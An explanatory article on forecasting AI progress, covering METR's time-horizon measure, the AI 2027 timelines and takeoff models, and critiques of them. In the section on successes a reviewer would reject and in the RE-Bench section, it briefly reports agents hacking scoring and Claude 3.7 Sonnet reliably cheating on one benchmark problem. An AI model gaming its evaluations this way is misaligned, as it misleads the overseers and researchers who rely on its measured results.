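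*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work a task requires. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed number of minutes. Here are both curves for the agent with the two-hour horizon.

| Required success rate | Horizon on METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
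|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds |

The curves are built to agree at 50%, but they differ almost threefold at 99%. Finding out which is right at that level would require a large number of short tasks, which is why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design errors, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

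METR's other reply to people who want a stricter standard is that the choice barely affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. If both keep doubling at the same rate, a stricter standard only means that models reach a stage later. With a doubling time of 131 days, they would reach any given task length about ten months later at 80% than at 50%, and nearly three years later at 99% on METR's curve. Those are large differences for a forecast meant to be accurate to within a year.

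A success rate can also hide whether an agent fails at random or on particular tasks. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would help only with the mixed third. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

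If failures are random, requiring a model to succeed on every one of several tries can lower its score sharply, even on easy tasks. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed five times in a row only 86% of the time. If a stage required a score of at least 95%, the model would reach it when scored on single tries but not when all five had to succeed. The stricter score is usually more useful for an agent that does a job hundreds of times a day.

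### Successes that a reviewer would reject

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that hacked the scoring or otherwise cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. To catch this, METR searches the runs with language models and keywords, and then several people check the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss makes the measured time horizon too long, especially at the top of the scale, where there are few tasks and each result carries more weight.

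Work can pass an automatic test without cheating and still be unusable. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, for poor code quality and for breaking the projects' conventions. A 50% horizon based on human review would probably be shorter but still exist, because reviewers presumably reject less of the passing work on tiny tasks. If they rejected half of it at every task length, no agent could get above 50%, and there would be no 50% horizon.

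METR concedes much of this. It says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. But it defends the trend in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

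The November 2026 update added messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the additions. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet earlier in the year METR had found agents recreating complex programs without access to the original code, work that would take a person weeks. The same generation of models can have a horizon of weeks on tasks where progress is easy to check, yet produce nothing useful when success depends on judgement, so any report of a horizon should include the type of task.

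### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty at every step of the calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

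Kwa and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line on the chart moves up without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, or under two years at the original pace. ErnestScribbler describes a bias that this argument doesn't cover and that only METR has the data to test. If the stronger testers took the harder tasks, they would have finished them faster than the others could, and the long tasks would look shorter than they are. That would distort the long end of the scale and change the doubling time.

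Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from which of 26 systems solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. This was roughly true over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

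This weakens the main attraction of the measure. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that benchmark points have no natural size, and hours seemed to offer a unit that everyone understands. But each additional hour of human work may not add the same amount of difficulty for a machine. The formula also permits two descriptions of the same progress. Measured in human hours, *h* has grown exponentially, while log₂ *h*, which the formula treats as the agent's ability, has risen in a fairly straight line.

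METR answers that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and Nguyen and Fithian accept the growth observed so far. They doubt that the relation between human time and difficulty must stay regular for longer tasks, and nobody has yet tested enough of those tasks to find out. The relation already fails in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where growth was often similar but the horizons were very different. On video understanding, human time predicted AI success so poorly that METR questioned whether the measure was sound there.

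*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the slope most directly, by comparing METR-style extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research work. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's.

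Naam's 26.7 hours may be too high. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, the comparable figure is eight hours. That is still 40 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some gap between tidy tasks and real research is expected, and a constant gap would only delay the forecasts, by about two years if the horizon doubles every 131 days. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend. If the difference in growth lasts, the delay will keep growing, and METR's point that errors in the level don't change the slope will not be a valid defense of forecasts about real research.

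## AI 2027: stages defined by working speed and replacement of researchers

A forecast based on METR's chart needs an end point, the horizon at which AI could do a particular job inside an AI company. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), that job was all the coding in AI research. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its coding in March 2027 and the rest of its research by August, and becomes superintelligent in December. The forecasters chose 2027 because it was the year they considered most likely, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

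Two supplements contain the definitions and calculations. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the supplements mostly set out the team's reasoning after the fact. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a large rewrite, so the team made few such changes. However, the calculations did influence how far apart the stages are.

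| Stage | Test | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench saturation | Scores about as well as the best human on a set of research engineering problems | None (used only in the supplement) |
| Superhuman coder | Does all coding in AI research, 30 times faster than the best engineer and in large numbers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the best AI researcher's whole job, with the same speed and numbers | August 2027 |
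| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

### What each clause of the superhuman coder adds

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the full definition of a superhuman coder. To have one, a company with 200 research engineers must be able to run 6,000 AI agents on 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks an average of 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. At that speed, an agent would take 16 minutes to do work that takes the engineer an eight-hour day.

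Comparing the agents with the best engineer sets a standard of quality. The agents must also handle coding in every researcher's specialty, so a system that excels at only one kind of program does not qualify. The word "coding" limits the stage to carrying out experiments, so people may still decide which experiments to run. Speed means the time taken to finish a task, so a system that writes code 100 times faster than a person but needs many attempts might not qualify. Heron, the invented system from earlier, would be too slow to qualify at 20 times human speed.

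The test requires a workforce of very fast agents, not just one, and the company must be able to run them on 5% of its computing power. Without that limit, a company could meet the test by using all its chips to run agents, leaving none for the experiments the agents were coding. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because they expected companies to be devoting about that share to automating research by then.

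Whether a model reaches this stage therefore depends partly on the company using it. The same model could qualify at a firm with plenty of computing power per engineer but not at one with less. Firms could also have made the stage easier to reach by dismissing engineers, so the definition uses the number of engineers a firm would have had if earlier trends had continued without automation.

Lifland gave a simpler definition of the superhuman coder on AXRP. An AI qualifies if the company would be indifferent between having it and having 30 copies of every human coder, all sped up 30 times. The team has since put more emphasis on a weaker stage, the automated coder, which only has to replace the existing coding staff.

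### RE-Bench and its saturation point

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning a small language model or making chip code run faster. Each problem comes with working code to improve, which scores 0. A strong human solution scores 1, and higher scores are possible. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, a little below the estimated ceiling of 1.67, and required the AI to cost no more than a person. The best score at the time was about 0.6. A logistic curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

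By the end of 2025 the best RE-Bench score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page reports a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, but that is the share of runs that reached METR's pass mark, the average human score for eight hours' work. A model could pass every time and still average far less than 1.5. Conversely, Gemini 3 Pro, which achieved the 1.13, passed only 35% of its runs in the Stanford data, perhaps because the 1.13 came from a survey whose rules allowed the best of several attempts.

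### Dating the stage by extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two dating methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It also requires a doubling time, which Lifland and Jurkovic set at 4.5 months, and the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, on which they disagreed widely.

Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company could probably automate the company's coding. To allow for METR's tidier tasks and less expert testers, Lifland raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, partly because METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

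They were also unsure about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a slowdown. The argument for the faster curve is that an agent able to do a 100-year task would need few new skills to do a 500-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones requires many. Lifland told AXRP that the 10% reduction per doubling was a crude choice that seemed "roughly reasonable".

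Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings, and reaching a month and a half of work (240 hours) takes 9.9. These doublings give the following waiting times from March 2025.

| Growth of the horizon | Ten years required | A month and a half required |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 29 months |

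The method then adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than those they have released. The results range from November 2027 to July 2031, all from the same starting horizon and initial doubling time. The full simulation draws these inputs from wide ranges and accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. Its median was 2027 for both forecasters.

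### Starting from a saturated benchmark

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which lists what an AI would still lack after saturating RE-Bench. Each gap ends in a milestone harder than the one before. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates from two professional forecasters.

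| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and automatic tests, 80% of the time | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in code bases of 500,000 lines rather than 20,000 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 18.3 |
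| Parallel projects | Handle several code bases that interact | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Meet the full definition | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to 75. Calendar time would be shorter because research speeds up in the model as the gaps close. Lifland's median date was 2028, Jurkovic's 2027 and FutureSearch's 2032. After allowing for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

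An AI that had crossed the first five gaps in the table could do a top engineer's coding, but might be no faster or cheaper than the engineer. The next row, cost and speed, adds an economic test to these tests of ability.

Lifland estimated how long that conversion would take from how quickly prices fall. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year. On RE-Bench, the cost of matching an earlier score had dropped tenfold in four months. Lifland estimated from these figures that a 30-fold saving would take between four months and a year and a half, then widened the range to between one month and four years. The midpoint of the wider range on a logarithmic scale is the 6.9 months in the table.

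In December 2025 Lifland added a correction to this step. The definition requires agents to be both fast and numerous, and a worker who is 30 times as fast is worth more than 30 ordinary ones. If a worker's value rises with the square of speed, each fast agent equals 900 ordinary workers, and having 30 times as many agents gives a factor of 27,000. Reaching that factor would take 0.7 years on the RE-Bench trend or 1.9 years using Epoch's prices. Jurkovic had suggested instead that companies would never let the cost of running models rise far above human wages, so the first capable system might already be cheap.

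The prices are data, but other rows rest mainly on judgement. For the feedback row, Lifland guessed that losing access to a scoring function would set progress back by 1 to 18 months, multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50% because earlier milestones would have covered part of the gap. OpenAI's o3-mini combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland accepted as "roughly right". Jurkovic had some evidence that AI performance on METR's messier tasks ran 7 to 15 months behind performance on the tidier ones, but still gave a median of only three months for the gap. The last row is an allowance for problems nobody had thought of.

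Epoch AI similarly argues that a high score on RE-Bench, the forecast's starting point, doesn't show that AI can automate AI research. RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and rarely involve several tasks at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The list of gaps is useful because it makes these differences explicit. FutureSearch's figures for the feedback and complexity gaps are much larger, which shows that informed people disagree about the size of those two.

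### Turning research years into months

After the superhuman coder stage, the forecast no longer uses a benchmark. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people would take to get from each stage to the next without AI's help or additional chips. It then divides this time by a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of research without AI that produce as much progress as one week with it.

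This multiplier covers only software, meaning better algorithms and data, so it is larger than the multiplier for overall AI capabilities. The forecast assumes that software accounts for half of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, a software multiplier of 5 then makes AI as a whole advance three times as fast. In the scenario, the software multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

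For the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher, the median estimate is 19 years of human-only research, and the multiplier at the start is 25. Dividing gives 0.76 years, or about nine months. But the AI keeps improving during those months, and by the end of the step the multiplier is 250. If it rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work proceeds, *H* years of human research take

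T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

calendar years. With *H* = 19, *a* = 25 and *b* = 250, that is 0.30 years, under four months, which matches the median from the simulation.

| Step | Human-only research | Multiplier, start to end | Time at the starting multiplier | Time with a rising multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 months | 5 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 9 months | 4 months |
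| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 2 months |

The published median for the step to SAR is about a month shorter than the table's figure, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. Altogether, research that would take humans 118 years takes about one year.

The 19-year figure assumes that automating the company's median researcher takes ten years of research and matching its best takes five more, so the total stock of research grows by a factor of 1.5. The next stage is defined as a jump twice as big, so the total is multiplied by 1.5 twice more. This raises it from 15 years to 33.75, a difference of about 19. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years, and the step would take 11 months instead of four. The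 forecast's 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Lifland told AXRP that these human-only years were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

The multipliers are estimates too. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them. They got the 5 by multiplying guesses about smaller effects, such as wasting less computing power. The same method gave 417 for a SAR, which they rejected as too high. They based their figure of 25 on surveys instead. One had only five respondents, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated how much faster progress would be with 30 copies of everyone working at 30 times the speed.

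The last two multipliers depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With better taste, researchers make more progress using the same chips. Eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person rather than its median one. Their median estimate for improving taste alone was 3.25 times faster. Two such improvements together give a factor of about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The final eightfold increase, to 2,000, comes from a similar estimate, reduced for diminishing returns.

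Nobody could test a system directly against the two highest stages, because there are no people at that level to compare it with. A company could, however, measure how fast an agent finishes coding tasks. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version from the AI Futures Project, emphasizes replacement and describes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as a system that makes all human researchers obsolete.

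### Greenblatt's ladder

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a different set of stages in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). The lower ones are called "3x AIs" and "10x AIs". A 3x AI is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three times faster, compared with having only the AI available in January 2023. This assumes the company can spend as much on running the AI as it does on salaries and has about six months to adapt.

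Greenblatt prefers this measure to overall progress because people who agree about a model's abilities may still disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow research. Converting the measure into overall progress requires assumptions about that slowdown. If software accounts for 40% of AI progress and the chip shortage cancels a quarter of the added speed, tripling labour makes software progress 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress is then 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6, or 1.6 times as fast. For 10x AIs, Greenblatt estimates 3.2, close to the overall figure of three implied by AI 2027's multiplier for a superhuman coder.

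The next stage is top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI. It beats the best human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much. Greenblatt first wrote "2x cheaper" but changed it because experts' wages should fall and the price of computing power should rise once AI outperforms them, which would move the threshold. The stage above TEDAI is "very generally superhuman" AI, which Greenblatt defines only loosely.

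Greenblatt thinks a SAR would probably come before a TEDAI, even though AI 2027 requires a SAR to work at 30 times human speed and a TEDAI needs only twice an expert's speed. A SAR has to excel only at AI research, while a TEDAI also has to overcome weaknesses in every other area, including vision. Read literally, neither definition includes the other. A system that dominated experts in every field at twice their speed would still be far too slow to count as a SAR.

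A reader of the post saw a problem with measuring uplift. Companies already train models on data that other models generated or graded, and the latest methods might not work at all without that help. If this help counts, AI had arguably more than doubled research labour before anyone noticed. Greenblatt replied that the measure covers only work that employees would otherwise do. The reader answered that an AI could be mediocre at such work but so good at mass-producing training material that it set off very rapid progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland draw a similar line in their thought experiment, where a team without AI can still use models to generate training data, but not to improve the training process.

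Greenblatt also guessed that 3x AIs would correspond to four hours on Ngo's t-AGI scale and 10x AIs to two days, marking each figure with three question marks. METR's time horizon for software tasks has since passed four hours, but Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift in 2026 at only about 2x. Ngo's stages cover far more than software, so the guess may still prove right.

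## Objections to the AI 2027 forecast and the authors' replies

AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors within weeks of its publication in April 2025, and its supplements soon attracted detailed criticism. Some critics attacked the calculations behind the dates, while others objected to the wording of the stages or the decision to present a forecast as a story. These objections need to be judged separately, because a bug in the code does not affect whether "superhuman coder" is a useful stage.

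In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the longest critique of the calculations, having worked through the timelines supplement and its code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length that December, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They had offered to pay people who found errors, and they paid titotal $500.

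### A horizon that becomes infinite on a fixed date

Lifland had given a 45% chance to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months. As *n* grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T / (1 − r). With *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the limit is 45 months. A horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 would pass every finite length by December 2028.

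| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Months from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 |
| 10 | 256 hours, about a month and a half of work | 29 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 40 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 43 |
| No limit | Infinite | 45 |

The formula for when the horizon reaches infinity, T / (1 − r), does not include the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, a horizon of one nanosecond would therefore reach infinity on the same day as a horizon of 15 minutes. When a Reddit user started the published simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. On the curve in the table, cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays reaching Lifland's requirement of ten working years by only eight months. The median moved further because more than half of the simulated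 futures followed other curves, on which the starting point matters more.

The AI Futures Project objects that the test shortens a system's time horizon without also lengthening its doubling time. The forecasters think doublings get easier because AI has become more capable, not because time has passed, so a system with a much shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. By that rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the test well, because the absurd input no longer produces an early date.

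Nobody had measured how much less time each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before. The original simulation drew most of its inputs from wide ranges but used the same 10% reduction in every accelerating run. The simulation stops using the curve when the horizon reaches the forecaster's requirement, before the curve goes to infinity, but the percentage still affects how soon that happens. A horizon of ten working years takes 28 months to reach if each doubling is 15% shorter than the last, 37 months at 10% and 51 months at 5%. Lifland accepted the criticism and used a range of percentages in the next version.

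### Reasons to expect faster doublings

The horizon on the median curve rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, and titotal asked what could cause that. A company's chips, data and staff hardly change in five weeks. AI's help with research can't be the cause either, because the simulation adds that effect separately.

Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that if AI will ever beat people at tasks of every length, growth in its time horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. METR's researchers made the same point when they introduced the measure.

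The argument holds if one accepts the definition, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland also tried to estimate the acceleration by intuition, rating how hard various steps would be before working out what the ratings implied. The ratings for going from one hour to four hours and from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%, so no single percentage matches both judgements. For the next model Lifland settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data poorly.

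In the comments on a later model from the AI Futures Project, a physicist rejected the idea of an infinite time horizon. The physicist argued that any AI is a finite system and that chess programs have kept improving steadily since they overtook people. An AI with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, the physicist thought, might already be a superhuman coder. The team replied that assuming exponential growth and a lower horizon requirement was reasonable, and that users could set the new model that way.

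That exchange shows how much the shape of the curve depends on how the stage is defined. In the supplement's figures, steady doublings reach a horizon of a month and a half of work only eight months after accelerating doublings reach ten years. Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether doublings accelerate and still give dates less than a year apart, if they also disagree about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

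Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew one of the original arguments for acceleration after titotal criticized it. The supplement had noted that companies used to keep finished models for months before releasing them and now release them sooner, which the forecasters took as a reason to expect faster growth. But METR's chart uses release dates, so a shrinking delay makes recent models look closer together than they were. As titotal showed, correcting for this would make recent growth look slower.

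### The fit to past data

The most consequential error concerned AI's help with research. The simulation started with a progress multiplier of about 1.1 and ended with 8.5, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, the actual gain from AI:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

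The forecast's published code made AI speed up research much too early. The fault showed when titotal ran the simulation backwards from 2025. The multiplier for AI's effect on research speed fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean AI had once slowed research down.

Correcting this line pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months, according to the AI Futures Project. Peter Johnson, another critic, also received $500. After both critics' corrections and a few of the team's own, Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

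The correction also improved the accelerating curve's fit to METR's older results from bad to good, and worsened the exponential curve's fit. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also give the oldest results little weight, because METR tested the early models on a separate set of very short tasks.

A good fit to so few points is weak evidence. To show this, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit the data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of it. The dates below are when the curves reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

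| Assumption | A month and a half of work (Jurkovic) | Ten years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's central inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
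| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and wrote that it "would have been very at home on our own blog".

The first two curves have since proved wrong, as no public model had a horizon anywhere near a month and a half by the end of 2026. Choosing among the others is still difficult. If the working-week horizon reported in November 2026 is a 50% figure, the corresponding 80% horizon is about eight hours. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, accelerating doublings would have given about seven hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. Steady doublings would have given eight hours at one every 3.6 months, or an hour and a half at one every seven months, METR's original estimate.

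The forecasters were right to expect faster growth than the long-run trend, though titotal had reasonably warned that the 2024 speed-up might be temporary. It is as uncertain now as it was in 2025 whether each doubling is taking less time than the last.

### A graph that did not come from the model

AI 2027's website had a graph of METR's results, with a curve running up through them to the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions of the graph with new results that fell on the curve. Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with the scenario's prediction but said it was much too early to tell.

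As titotal discovered, the curve was a separate sketch, not a run of the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph left out the two oldest systems and showed one newer system with a 30-minute horizon, although METR had measured 15 minutes. The team later found another bug, which made the curve rise faster in 2025 than even the caption implied.

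The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and said it should have used a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. It argued that a typical run of the model had lower horizons in 2025, so the new results would have been above that run and looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. This is a fair point about the direction of the error, but it doesn't answer the complaint that readers were checking new results against a curve that no version of the model had produced.

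The forecast's use of RE-Bench had a similar problem. Each forecaster entered a range of saturation dates by hand, and the simulation used these instead of the dates from the logistic curve that the supplement had fitted to past scores. Jurkovic's range began months before the fitted one. The level at which the curve flattened was also a judgement. When titotal let the data determine it, the curve flattened close to the scores AI had already achieved and never reached saturation.

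Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the judgement about the ceiling because human solutions to the problems had already scored higher than titotal's fitted maximum. They also argued that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they have reason to distrust it. But they agreed that the text should have made the adjustments clearer, and that the RE-Bench step, partly left over from a version written before METR published its time horizons, served little purpose. Titotal also overreached by calling the omission of the hand-entered dates a falsehood, and apologised after learning that a table in the supplement listed them.

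### Amdahl's law and the breadth of a stage

Steve Newman, who wrote *Toward Better AI Milestones*, accepted the forecast's arithmetic but doubted its large progress multipliers. Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025) applies a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 95 days' worth of it instantly. The other five days still take five days, so the project is 20 times faster and no improvement in the AI can raise that figure. If the AI is only 30 times faster than people at its share, the project takes about eight days and the gain is 12 times.

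In AI 2027's later stages, almost no work can remain at human speed. The table shows how many hours of a 2,000-hour working year could stay at human speed if AI did everything else instantly.

| Stage | Progress multiplier | Most work left at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 400 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 80 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 8 hours |
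| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 1 hour |

Newman doubted that automation could be so complete. Building a model also involves cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest.

The forecasters had anticipated the objection, arguing that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a better researcher can shorten the list. A team that learns as much from one well-chosen experiment as it used to learn from ten can progress ten times as fast, even if each experiment takes as long as before. Newman replied that research involves much more than choosing and running experiments, and that choosing well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

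Ryan Greenblatt then argued in the comments that Newman had read the stages too narrowly. To illustrate the law, Newman had imagined 200 research activities, ten of which AI could barely help with. If those ten made up 1% of the work, they would limit the overall speedup to 100 times. Greenblatt answered that a SAR must, by definition, match the best human researchers at any activity that would otherwise hold up the work. It also runs 30 times faster than they do. The last 1% would therefore go 30 times faster too, raising the limit to 3,000 times.

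Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean a person with that job title. Greenblatt thought a SAR would have to beat people at "basically everything except vision", but later softened this to being competitive with the best human experts. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the objection as it applied to progress after each stage. Lifland acknowledged that he had not put much effort into defining which activities counted, and leaned towards excluding data collection.

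The broad definition answers Newman's original argument, but it requires the hardest research tasks to be automated before a company has a SAR. If a company's AI can do 95% of its research in 2028 and the remaining 5% in 2031, then on Newman's first reading the company has a SAR in 2028, with a gain of at most 20 times. On Greenblatt's reading it has no SAR until 2031, when that limit no longer applies. The company's research speeds up at the same time under both readings.

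Newman therefore considered raising the estimate of how long the stages would take to reach. A company would have to build a system close to superhuman at everything without having such a system to help. AI 2027 allows four years of human-only research to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Without an agreed list of the activities a SAR must cover, nobody can tell whether four years is enough. Fixing the simulation's code would not solve this problem, because the fault is in the definition of the stage.

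The superhuman coder automates only coding, so Amdahl's law still applies to it in full. The forecast accounts for this by giving that stage a progress multiplier of only five.

Greenblatt thought that critics of the larger multipliers should focus on computing power, because AI researchers who think faster do not get more chips for their experiments. Progress would then depend heavily on how much more an AI with better judgement could get from the same chips. If the best employee gets ten times as much from them as the median employee, an AI that is twice as far above the best as the best is above the median would get 100 times as much as the best. Greenblatt found this extrapolation reasonable but aggressive, and also suspected that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only research times somewhat too long, which on balance would make takeoff slower. Newman still found the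 multipliers hard to believe but admitted that this might be a failure of intuition.

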